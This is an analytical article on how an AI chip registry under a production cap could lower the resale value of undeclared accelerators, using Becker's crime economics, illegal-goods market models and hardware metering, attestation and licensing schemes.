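# Chip registries and the resale value of undeclared AI accelerators

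## What a chip registry is and why resale value matters to deterrence

An AI chip registry is an official record of accelerators, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. Each entry gives a licensed chip's identity (normally a serial number), its owner and its location. No treaty organization appears to run a registry, but researchers have proposed several since 2023. Governments could use one to back up a production cap, an agreed limit on how many accelerators the world's chip plants may make in a given period.

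Suppose such a cap is in force and a chip plant has used up its quota for the year. The plant still has the machines and expertise to make another 10,000 accelerators without telling anyone. Those chips would be undeclared, meaning nobody would count them against the cap or enter them in the registry. One reason for the plant's managers to hold back is that inspectors might catch them. The other is that a plant that makes chips for sale needs buyers, and if the law lets buyers use only chips with a registry entry, most will pay less for an undeclared chip than for an identical declared one. How well a registry deters secret production depends largely on the size of that price difference.

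### When cheating pays

Economists usually analyze a choice like this with a model that Gary Becker of the University of Chicago published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that paper, assumed that a person commits an offense if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He wrote the expected utility of an offense as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

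where Y is the income from the offense, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U a function that translates money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk the function U drops out, and the offense is worth Y − pf.

Becker had robbery, tax evasion and traffic violations in mind, but the model carries over to a factory. Let n be the number of undeclared chips, v the price each one fetches, c the cost of making it, and F the total penalty if inspectors catch the plant. A risk-neutral plant gains from cheating when

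n(v − c) > pF

Fines raise F. Inspectors at the plant gate and cameras on the production line raise p. A registry that scares off buyers works on the other side of the inequality, by lowering v. (The division is not perfectly clean, because an inspector who finds an unlisted chip in a buyer's server has evidence that some plant has cheated, so a registry raises p a little as well.)

The cost c includes more than silicon and labor, because Becker compares an offense with the best alternative use of the offender's resources, and a plant has good alternatives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, points out that some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips. The cost c therefore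 includes the profit a plant gives up on phone chips.

The less an undeclared chip sells for, the smaller the penalty needed to deter a plant from making it. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used accelerator, at around $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. The other figures used here, a full cost of $6,250 per chip and a one-in-five chance of detection, are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. At the market price, the plant makes a profit of $250 million on 10,000 undeclared chips, and only a penalty above $1.25 billion would deter it. At half that price, the profit falls to about $94 million, and a penalty of about $470 million would outweigh it. At a fifth of the market price, the plant only recovers its costs, so even a small fine is enough. Profit falls faster than price because the cost of making a chip stays the same. A cap that made accelerators scarce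 would weaken deterrence, because it would raise the price of every chip, including undeclared ones.

Governments could raise the fine instead of lowering the resale price. In Becker's analysis, catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it, so a government can deter risk-neutral offenders equally well at lower cost with fewer police and heavier fines. This argument is weaker for a chip plant under an arms-control treaty, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and a government that depends on the plant, or that ordered the secret run, may refuse to collect anything. A lower resale price doesn't require that government's cooperation, though it does depend on the governments of the buyers. It also reduces the plant's gain whether or not the plant is caught, since the gain, Y, appears in both the "caught" and "not caught" terms of Becker's formula, while the fine,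 f, appears only in the "caught" term.

Timing matters too. In Becker's version the offender keeps the income and then pays the fine. FindLaw, a legal reference site, carries a variant in which a convicted offender pays the fine and gets no gain. If inspectors seize the chips before the plant has sold any, the condition for profitable cheating becomes

(1 − p)nv − nc > pF

and in the example above the penalty that deters at the full market price drops from $1.25 billion to about $940 million. A registry could help here indirectly. If cautious buyers make undeclared chips slow to sell, the plant has to store them for longer, and inspectors have longer to find them.

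### From designer to data center

None of this works unless the authority has a trustworthy count of the legal chips. The way accelerators reach their users makes one feasible.

A company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip and orders it from a plant, most often one owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The plant prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Workers there or at other facilities cut the wafers into dies, package each die with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and test the result. Server builders install the finished accelerators, usually eight to a machine, and sell the machines to data centers directly or through resellers.

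Very few firms are at the top of this chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that most AI chips are made on a generation of its process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate HBM, and a single firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced plants rely on. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a possible US registry in 2024, put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of the market for high-end AI chips at more than 95 percent. It noted that most other designers keep their chips and sell cloud access to them. China complicates this picture because its domestic supply chain, though still emerging, already produces some notable accelerators.

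Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observed that the facilities that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the plants that make them. He therefore wanted a chain of custody that starts when a wafer leaves the plant and makes the last holder responsible for anything missing.

The same bottlenecks hinder a cheating plant, because a die needs memory and packaging to become an accelerator. To finish 10,000 undeclared chips, the managers would need a memory supplier who keeps quiet and, unless their company does its own packaging, a packager who does the same. Otherwise, they would need parts skimmed from declared production. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor the fabrication of both memory and logic chips, and then testing, packaging and assembly.

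### Undeclared chips and smuggled chips

A smuggler takes a chip that a plant made openly and moves it to someone whom export rules bar from having it. The chip has a genuine serial number and a paper trail up to the point of theft or diversion, so an inspector can detect the loss by visiting the owner listed in the registry and finding the chip missing. This check can't detect an undeclared chip, because it was never in the registry. Inspectors have to find the chip itself or notice that a plant has used more wafers or memory than its declared output explains.

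Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on export policy, which can change. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a US regulation of January 2026 that permitted sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an accelerator that Washington had previously banned for export there. A shipment that was illegal one year could be legal the next. An export license would not make an undeclared chip legal, because the chip breaks the production cap wherever it goes.

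No production cap is in force, so there is no market in undeclared chips to observe. The closest substitute is the trade in smuggled chips, including the prices that buyers in China pay. Smuggled chips have genuine identities, which undeclared chips would lack, so the prices of smuggled chips are probably higher than what the same buyers would pay for undeclared ones. A global cap could offset some of that difference if it made all accelerators scarce.

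### What earlier authors wanted a registry for

The registry idea grew out of Shavit's work on how governments could verify that nobody trains a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Under his proposal, accelerators would save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of a developer's chips. The sample would prove little if the developer kept a few thousand more chips at a secret site, so Shavit also proposed a chip-owner directory. He counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometers or finer, the range that suits efficient AI chips. An international consortium could rule out secret stockpiles by monitoring production at these plants and recording each chip's final owner. Owners would have to report resales and damaged chips, and the random inspections would also test whether the directory was accurate.

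In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar conclusion when they asked how one country could locate another's AI hardware. They preferred tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while covert sites may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training will let many small sites work as one. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) classed an international chip registry under "visibility", meaning the ability to track who develops and uses advanced AI. They listed enforcement tools, such as physical limits on the networking between chips, under a separate heading and did not include the registry there.

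In the United States, the motive for a registry was export control. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explained that exporters and Commerce Department officials lack the reliable information that well-targeted controls require. Convergence Analysis thought a registry would probably reduce smuggling immediately. It would also make it easier to introduce later rules, such as mandatory security features on chips or limits on how much computing power an organization may have. The group proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, run the registry. Registering chips at manufacture would be simple, since only two or three American vendors would have to comply.

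Tracking the chips through later sales abroad would be much harder. The US would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It would also have to threaten to remove firms from American supply chains if they fail to report. Convergence Analysis was considering smuggling, but the threat would work equally well against undeclared chips. A data center that could lose its future supply of legal accelerators has good reason to turn down a cheap illegal batch.

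Two proposals from 2025 combine a registry with production limits. In one, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "pause button" for AI training that includes a global registry of computing hardware and quotas on chip production. They write that traceability "prevents black-market flows, and supports both compliance and deterrence." This is the closest any of these authors comes to the resale argument, but the passage does not explain how the deterrence would work.

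The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each member state to submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Owners would need approval to move chips. A separate article would allow limits on annual production, so that no country could build up a stockpile, leave the agreement and race ahead.

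None of these authors lists lowering the resale value of undeclared chips among the purposes of a registry, probably because of the adversary they have in mind. Scher and Thiergart, like the later draft treaty, focus mainly on states that might run secret AI projects. A state that wants accelerators for its own use does not care about their resale value, so a registry cannot deter it by lowering that value. The resale argument applies to plants that cheat for money and to the middlemen who would carry the chips to buyers.

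The draft treaty's register covers only clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Below that threshold, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip and every sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments have cataloged the clusters. The threshold is sensible for their purpose, since they estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the amount of training that the treaty prohibits. But a plant with undeclared chips could exploit it by selling 10,000 H100-class chips in 625 lots of 16. The treaty would still forbid each sale, though none of the buyers would have to appear in the register.

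## What an undeclared chip is worth to different buyers

Owning an undeclared chip would be illegal, so its value to each of those 625 small buyers would depend on what the authorities could do to that buyer. A reachable buyer is one that the registry's member states can inspect, fine or cut off from future supply. An out-of-reach buyer operates in a non-member, sanctioned or complicit state, or hides well enough to escape inspection.

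Some companies are in between. Many Chinese technology firms avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. American inspectors cannot enter these firms' data centers, but the firms have business abroad to lose, and that alone makes them warier customers.

### The most a reachable buyer would pay

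A buyer who wants a chip for the money it earns can value it like any other machine. Let r be the chip's yearly income after power, hosting and other running costs, T the number of years it stays useful, and d the discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar is worth next year than today. A declared chip is then worth

r/(1 + d) + r/(1 + d)² + … + r/(1 + d)^T

With r = $20,000, T = 4 and d = 10 percent, that comes to about $63,400. All the inputs in this example are illustrative, and the results are calculations rather than observed prices.

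An undeclared chip earns less even if nobody finds it, because its owner can't call the manufacturer when it breaks. Let s be the share of income lost this way, h the chance in any year that inspectors find the chip, and F the fine for having it. Assume that inspectors who find the chip also confiscate it, and that the owner then loses all of that year's income.

In the first year, the owner has a chance of 1 − h of earning (1 − s)r and a chance of h of paying F. The expected result is (1 − h)(1 − s)r − hF. The second year looks the same, except that it only happens if the chip survived the first, so the owner multiplies by 1 − h. By year t the chip has had to survive t − 1 inspections. Discounting each year and adding them up gives the most the buyer would pay:

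sum over t = 1 to T of (1 − h)^(t−1) × [(1 − h)(1 − s)r − hF] / (1 + d)^t

With s = 10 percent, the example works out as follows.

| Chip | Yearly chance of discovery | Fine per chip | Most a buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | n/a | n/a | $63,400 |
| Undeclared | 5% | none | $50,600 |
| Undeclared | 5% | $50,000 | $43,200 |
| Undeclared | 20% | none | $34,600 |
| Undeclared | 20% | $50,000 | $10,600 |

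Lost support alone lowers the price by about $6,300. The risk of confiscation lowers it by another $22,500, excluding any fines, because a chip with a 20 percent chance of discovery each year has only a 41 percent chance of going undiscovered for all four years.

The fine that brings the price to zero is the one that makes the expression in square brackets zero:

F = (1 − h)(1 − s)r / h

To deter a buyer, the fine per chip would have to be about $72,000 if the annual chance of discovery is 20 percent, and $342,000 if it is 5 percent. The chip's life and the discount rate don't affect these figures, because a chip that is a bad bet in its first year is equally bad in every later one. In theory, heavy fines can make up for rare inspections, as in Becker's original model, but a firm with 16 undeclared chips would owe almost $5.5 million at the higher figure, while the chips would bring it about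 $290,000 a year. Many small firms would go bankrupt instead of paying, and the full fine will not deter a buyer who expects to do that.

The formula assumes the owner earns nothing from a chip in the year it is discovered. If inspectors come halfway through the year on average, the owner keeps half that year's income, and the price at a 20 percent chance of discovery with no fine rises from $34,600 to about $38,900. The formula also assumes the buyer is indifferent to risk. An inspector who finds one undeclared chip in a server room will probably find the rest, so the owner could lose them all on the same day, and a cautious buyer would pay less than the prices in the table.

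### Checking the inputs against current rents

An income of $20,000 a year is $2.28 for every hour of the year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the transaction price for an Nvidia H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, against a median advertised rate of $3.53. At $2.74, a chip that never sits idle brings in $24,000 a year, which would leave $20,000 if running costs took a sixth. Longer contracts have been somewhat cheaper. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 participants in the rental market, put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), up from $1.70 the previous October. So $20,000 a year is a reasonable estimate for an H100 that is nearly always in use, but a generous one otherwise.

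Newer chips earn far more. The startup Liquid Compute, which tracks over 200 data center companies, put the rent of an Nvidia B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85 a few days later, without naming the index behind it. Even the lower figure comes to $63,000 a year before costs. Suppose a B300 clears $50,000 of that after costs. A $72,000 fine with a 20 percent chance of discovery makes an undeclared H100 worthless to a reachable buyer, but an undeclared B300 would still be worth about $52,000. A fixed fine will therefore gradually stop deterring buyers as chips improve.

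The formula also holds rents constant, and they have not been. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history in which one-year H100 contracts go for $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, before the recovery. Four years may be too short a life, however. Accountants often write these chips off over six, and the venture capital firm a16z found that rents for every model it tracked were 9 to 143 percent higher than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. (The firm invests in AI companies.)

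Extending the example to six years raises the value of a declared chip by 37 percent, to $87,100. An undeclared chip with a 20 percent chance of discovery and no fine gains only 18 percent, to $40,900. Its buyer expects less from years five and six because inspectors will probably have taken the chip by then, so a registry costs cheaters more when chips last longer.

A discount rate of 10 percent is probably low. SemiAnalysis reports that chip rental companies with long contracts usually lock in returns "in the teens", and someone buying illegal hardware would presumably want at least as much. At 15 percent, the declared chip is worth $57,100 and the undeclared one is worth $31,500, again assuming a 20 percent chance of discovery and no fine.

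The figure for lost support has the least evidence behind it. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and called diversion "a recipe for failure". But the company has a strong reason to discourage smuggling, and it did not say how much income an owner loses without support. If the loss were 20 percent instead of 10, the price would fall by about $3,800 at a 20 percent chance of discovery. A chip locked to run only with a license would have s = 100 percent and be worthless to anyone who couldn't break the lock.

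Nobody has measured how often a registry's inspectors would find an undeclared chip (h), so the choice between 5 and 20 percent is a guess. That choice affects the price more than any other uncertainty in the example.

### When the buyer could get a legal chip instead

The prices in the table assume that the buyer has no better option. A reachable buyer usually has one, because declared chips are also on sale. Scher and colleagues' 2025 price for an H100 was $31,250. At that price, a buyer who values a declared chip at $63,400 gains about $32,000. If the same buyer values an undeclared chip at $34,600, they would gain as much from it only if it sold for less than $2,500. That is well below the plant's assumed cost of $6,250 per chip, so the plant would not make it.

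A tight production cap changes this. If declared chips become so scarce that their price climbs to $63,400, the buyer gains nothing by buying one and will pay up to the full $34,600 for an undeclared chip. The same holds for a buyer who can't get a declared chip at any price because the quota has run out. In general, a reachable buyer will pay the price of a declared chip, which the cap determines, minus a discount for the risk and the lost support. The registry and its penalties determine that discount, which is $28,800 in this case.

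### Who gets the chips, and at what price

An out-of-reach buyer with the same income per chip and no fear of discovery would value the chip at about $57,100 (h = 0, s = 10 percent). Rents in China suggest that the income figure is realistic for such a buyer. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from a Chinese price-reporting firm, lists a top rate of 85,000 yuan a month for an H100 server in September 2026, or about $19,000 per chip per year for a server of eight chips. An out-of-reach buyer who wants chips for a weapons program or a race to build better AI models might pay far more than rental income would justify.

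Suppose the plant has 10,000 undeclared chips to sell, and that reachable buyers will pay $10,600 a chip and out-of-reach buyers $57,100. The plant will sell to the highest bidders first, so if out-of-reach buyers want 10,000 chips or more, they will take the whole batch at about $57,100 each. Raising the fine on reachable buyers from $50,000 to $500,000 would make no difference, because they would not get any chips at either level. At most, the registry has removed bidders who would otherwise have paid up to $63,400 a chip.

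If out-of-reach buyers want only 4,000 chips, the other 6,000 have to go to buyers who will pay at most $10,600. Middlemen could then buy at that low price and resell to the high bidders, which would lower the price of all the chips. A plant that expected this would make only 4,000. The registry would then have prevented the production of 6,000 undeclared chips without lowering the price of the rest.

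Excluding reachable buyers therefore lowers the price only once out-of-reach buyers have all the chips they want. At present they are far from that point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* put China's total supply of AI chips for 2026 at up to 3.5 million and demand at well over 5 million. A batch of 10,000 would close less than 1 percent of that gap. But these figures describe a country under American export controls, and a global cap would make little sense without China. If China joined and enforced the registry at home, most of this demand would come from reachable buyers, and the price would depend on how many chips the remaining holdouts could absorb.

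A recent episode in the legal rental market roughly shows what happens when a rule removes many bidders. From November 19, 2026, the United States required data centers to get approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Data centers in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American ones. Liquid Compute's B300 rent fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Its chief executive attributed the drop to the extra supply.

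B300 rents fell only slightly because other customers were willing to pay almost as much. The fall is weak evidence that the rule lowered rents, since B300 rents had already started to fall in October, and EconoTimes reported that rents for three other Nvidia models rose in the last week of November.

The final buyer pays more than the plant receives, because someone has to connect the two without a contract that a court would enforce. 华尔街见闻's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s"), an October 2026 article from the Chinese magazine Caijing, describes this work. One would-be middleman spent two months looking for smuggled B300 servers in Shenzhen and did not close a single deal. A woman who said she had one in stock said its owner would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. A customer who claimed to have the money sent fake bank records. Another middleman told the magazine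 that each extra intermediary shields the seller from a layer of risk. Each intermediary also wants a commission, and a secret chip plant would have more reason than most sellers to keep several between itself and its customers.

### Punishing sellers and punishing buyers

Enforcement against sellers of an illegal good tends to raise its price, while enforcement against buyers tends to lower what sellers receive. Becker, Murphy and Grossman explain why in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), using drugs as their main example.

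They start with many competing sellers who all have the same constant cost per unit. When police catch a seller, they confiscate the goods and impose a fine. To break even, sellers must charge

(c + A + pG) / (1 − p)

where c is the cost of producing the good legally, A the added cost of hiding the work and of trading without courts, p the chance of getting caught, and G the fine per unit. (The paper uses F for this fine; G avoids confusion with the fine on buyers.) The division by 1 − p is there because the goods that get through have to pay for the ones that police confiscate.

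If c = $6,250 and p = 20 percent, as in the earlier example of a cheating plant, and we assume A = $2,000 and G = $20,000, the break-even price is about $15,300. Doubling the fine raises it to $20,300. Competition keeps the price at the break-even level, so buyers pay the sellers' fines.

Drug enforcement aims to raise the street price, because a higher price means less drug use. Under a cap on chip production, raising the price can backfire. A secret plant would enter a market that smugglers already supply, and the smugglers' costs would largely set the price. A prosecution that makes smuggling riskier therefore raises the price the plant can charge without changing its costs.

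Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. After American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, the black-market supply of B300 servers in China began to shrink, and by April their price had nearly doubled from late 2025, to about $1 million. The industry sources who told Reuters this also cited strong demand, so the crackdown explains only part of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reported that sellers were quoting about $3 million in November.

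Governments can avoid some of this by choosing their targets. Becker and colleagues distinguish marginal suppliers, who barely cover their costs, from more efficient ones, who would stay in business at a lower price. Driving out marginal suppliers raises the price. Enforcement against efficient suppliers mostly reduces their profits, which Becker and colleagues consider wasteful if the aim is to reduce consumption. A plant that can make a $57,100 chip for $6,250 is a very efficient supplier, and here the aim is to take away its profit. Inspecting the plant does that without making cheating more profitable for other plants, or at least raises their potential profit much less than catching smugglers at the airport does.

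The effect of penalizing buyers depends on how supply responds. Let K be the cost per chip that enforcement imposes on a buyer, including the risk of a fine. In the simple version of the model, sellers have constant costs and can't sell below them, so the sale price stays the same. Buyers bear all of K on top of that price and buy fewer chips.

The price sellers receive falls only if the cost of supplying one more unit rises with output. Becker and colleagues also consider this case, in which the full price to the buyer, P, equals the seller's marginal cost plus K. As buyers cut back, sellers no longer need to produce the units that cost them the most, so the price they receive falls.

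How far it comes down depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises. Rearranging the paper's equation shows that, for a small penalty, each dollar of K lowers the seller's price by

demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

with both written as positive numbers. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and supply an elasticity of 2, the seller loses 20 cents per dollar and the buyer bears the other 80. If the plant has already made its chips and can only sell them or scrap them, the supply elasticity is zero and the seller loses the whole dollar. The equation applies to a penalty that every buyer faces. When out-of-reach buyers are taking the entire batch, a penalty on everyone else has no effect on the price at all.

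Both kinds of enforcement work better when demand responds more to price. Becker and colleagues cite estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs that center on about 0.5, though they warn that reliable data are scarce. At that elasticity, a crackdown that raises sellers' costs by 20 percent reduces sales by about 10 percent and raises total spending on drugs by about 10 percent. Sellers are no richer on average, because their costs have risen too, but those who escape arrest make larger profits than before.

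No comparable estimate exists for accelerators. SemiAnalysis described the demand driving up rents as "relatively inelastic (for now)" because, by its own estimate, AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. The firm sells data on this market and arranges some of its deals.

Reachable buyers can switch to declared chips, so their demand for undeclared ones should be much more sensitive to price. Out-of-reach buyers have fewer substitutes, but they have some. In April, Chinese companies that could no longer afford a B300 server were looking into renting one for up to 190,000 yuan a month, and chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers can do part of the work. The November American rule closed off much of the rental market abroad. A registry that did the same would keep reachable data centers from serving out-of-reach customers, but those customers would then be willing to pay more for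 undeclared chips because they would have fewer alternatives.

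## Giving licensed chips an identity that undeclared chips lack

Fines and confiscation lower the price of an undeclared chip only if an inspector can tell it from a declared one. A plant makes both from the same masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), and they run equally well. Declared chips therefore need a mark, which could be a printed serial number, a number stored in the silicon, a secret key, or a lock that keeps the chip from running without permission. The most likely forger is the plant itself, which has every machine used to make the original.

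### Serial numbers

A printed serial number is the cheapest mark, which the packaging company or server builder adds at almost no cost. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" between states that would start at roughly this level. Each state-of-the-art chip would get a unique ID, digital or physical, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry. On-chip security features would come in a later phase. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as feasible in under a year.

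A number printed on a chip does little to stop a dishonest plant, because the plant can print the same number again, as Koushanfar points out in *Hardware Metering*, a survey of ways to track chips after manufacture. Storing the number in the silicon, by burning out a pattern of microscopic fuses, makes it harder for everyone else to forge, since a reseller would have to open the package and probe the chip. But the plant can still burn the same pattern into as many chips as it likes.

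A plant with extra chips can invent numbers for them or copy the numbers of declared chips. An inspector who looks up an invented number finds no entry. A copied number passes the lookup, and inspectors catch it only if they notice that two chips share it.

### Counting chips by their identities

Researchers have worked on a commercial version of this problem for 25 years. A contract plant has the designer's complete blueprint, so it can make extra copies and sell them on the side, which is called overbuilding. Hardware metering techniques let the designer track production. Passive metering identifies chips so that the designer can count them, while active metering keeps each chip locked until the designer releases it.

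Koushanfar and Qu (2001), in a paper also called *Hardware Metering*, introduced the passive kind. They left a small part of each chip's control circuits programmable, so that every chip could differ slightly inside and still do the same job. A designer who finds two identical chips, or one that the plant never reported, has proof of overbuilding. In one of their examples, the plant makes two copies of each of 1,000 distinct chips. Checking 50 chips at random gives a 47 percent chance of finding a matching pair, and checking 100 raises it to 93 percent.

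A plant that exceeded a global quota would copy a much smaller share of the numbers. Suppose there are 1 million declared chips and 10,000 undeclared ones (illustrative figures again). If the undeclared chips have invented numbers, inspectors have to check about 300 random chips for a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the undeclared chips have copied numbers, inspectors have to check about 17,500, because they need to draw both a copy and its original. Both results assume that inspectors can draw from all chips, including those held by buyers they can't reach.

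A complete registry catches copied chip numbers better than sampling does, because the duplicate shows up as soon as a second owner tries to register the same number. A careful plant would therefore copy the numbers of chips that have burned out, so the authority would have to cancel those numbers promptly.

A chip's identifying number is much harder to copy if it comes from the chip's own imperfections. Koushanfar describes circuits called physical unclonable functions, or PUFs, which turn tiny random differences between transistors into a string of bits. The plant can't control these differences, so it can't make a second chip with the same string. But every extra chip also has its own valid string and lacks only a registry entry, so a plant that can add entries can register extra chips without copying any numbers.

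### Secret keys and attestation

If a chip identifies itself only by sending a fixed number, a computer placed between the chip and the inspector can copy that number and send it too. Attestation prevents this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the authority keeps the matching public key on file. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. Each check uses a new number, so a recording of an earlier answer will fail. The authority also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a licensed chip.

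*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips regularly confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them. It presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and does not claim perfect security.

How much attestation hinders a dishonest plant depends on where the private key comes from. If the plant loads the key onto the chip, it can keep a copy and put it in a second chip. If the chip generates the key itself when it first powers up, for instance from a physical unclonable function (PUF), no one has a copy. The plant can then produce everything except the certificate, and the authority can stop issuing certificates when the quota runs out.

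An official would still have to watch each certificate request come from a real chip. Otherwise, the plant could generate one key pair on a laptop, get a certificate for it, and load the pair into ten chips built to accept it. The signing circuit is small, so the main cost is probably the staff and secure equipment at the factory.

### Activation locks

A chip without a certificate still works for an owner who never has to show one. Active metering is meant to prevent this. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) describes the first published scheme, in which the designer locks each chip and can later disable it remotely.

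The lock is in the chip's control circuit, which moves through a set of internal states. The designer adds a huge number of useless states, and on power-up the chip's physical unclonable function (PUF) puts it in one of them at random. Only the right sequence of inputs leads to a working state, and only the designer can work out that sequence. Each added memory bit doubles the number of states, so with 30 extra bits, the chance that a chip starts in a working state is about one in a billion.

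EPIC (*Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits*), which Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published in 2008, relies on cryptographic keys. As Koushanfar explains it, the designer inserts extra logic gates on selected wires, and the chip computes wrong results until it receives an unlocking code. Each chip generates its own key pair at first power-up. The plant sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the code, then signs the message and sends it back. No other chip can decrypt that message, and the chip rejects any message without the designer's signature. The plant must request a code for every chip it wants to unlock, so the designer can use its log of requests to count production.

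Researchers have broken many published locking schemes, and *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes numerous proposals and the attacks that followed.

*ICtoken* (2024) combines a lock with an ownership record. A plant can't sell an overbuilt chip under the designer's brand, because the designer never enrolled it. The lock also keeps the chip from working if someone enrolls it under a different brand. A non-member state could try to get around a production cap in a similar way, by opening its own registry and entering undeclared chips in it.

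### Offline licensing

EPIC's lock stays open once it has been unlocked. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a lock that closes again after a set number of clock cycles. The regulator issues a small file, called a license, that names one chip and the number of cycles it may run. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which is about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The license is called "offline" because the owner can carry the file to a chip with no internet connection.

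When the chip starts up, its firmware (built-in software) checks that the license names this chip, carries a higher number than any license used before, and has the regulator's genuine signature. The chip then runs normally while a meter counts down, and stops at zero until the owner supplies another license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licenses to temporary passwords and includes a milder version, in which a chip with an expired license keeps running at reduced capacity.

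Petrie considered how an owner might cheat. An owner could install old firmware that has no lock, so the chip needs a counter that only moves forward and blocks earlier versions. An owner could also try to use a license twice, so the chip has to record used licenses in memory that the owner can't rewrite. The chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this, in which case each license would have to last a long time.

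An attacker who can change a chip's ID could run thousands of chips on one license. This is a serious gap if the attacker is a chip plant, which can give every extra chip the same ID from the start. Petrie mentions an alternative, intended for chips without secure memory, that would also help here. Each time the chip starts, it generates a new request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. Every clone would need its own signature, so the regulator would notice one ID being used for far more than 24 hours a day.

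### Who holds the keys

Hardware metering is meant to protect the designer, so the designer holds the keys. That works under a production cap if the plant is cheating alone, because a designer who ordered 100,000 chips will notice 110,000 requests. But a designer earns money on every chip it sells, and it has the customers that a contract plant lacks. If the designer is in on the scheme, or if one company both designs and makes the chips, it can issue valid identities to its own undeclared output, and the registry will certify those chips. Petrie thought that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a license, for the milder reason that they might approve too many to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

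An independent body could issue the identities instead. Koushanfar describes a precedent from the design industry, where one chip may contain blocks from several companies that don't trust each other or the plant. A certificate authority receives the blueprint before production and the chips' unclonable IDs afterward, then collects the unlocking codes from the companies involved. Under a production cap, such a body could keep a sealed signing machine at each packaging or testing site, load it with the year's quota, and let it count down to zero.

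*COMA* (2019) criticizes earlier active metering for unlocking chips before the plant has tested them, which could let the plant ship defective ones. Unlocking chips before testing could also let a plant exceed its quota by overreporting failures. Suppose a plant unlocks 12,500 chips, and 10 percent fail the test. If it reports that 20 percent failed and receives replacements for all of them, it has 1,250 good, fully certified chips that no longer count against the quota. The authority could prevent this by issuing the permanent identity only after the final test, or by replacing a failed chip only after the authority's staff have destroyed it.

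A single issuer is also a single target for bribery, theft or pressure from the government of the country where it operates. Petrie suggests requiring each license to be signed by several regulators, or by a set fraction of them, such as two-thirds. With nine signatories and a threshold of six, a cheat would have to corrupt six, and a group that wanted to block a rival's legal chips would need four. Each signatory could also keep its own tally of certificates and compare it with the quota. Joint signing would take longer and cost more, but a country that suspects a rival's regulator has little reason to accept licenses with only one signature.

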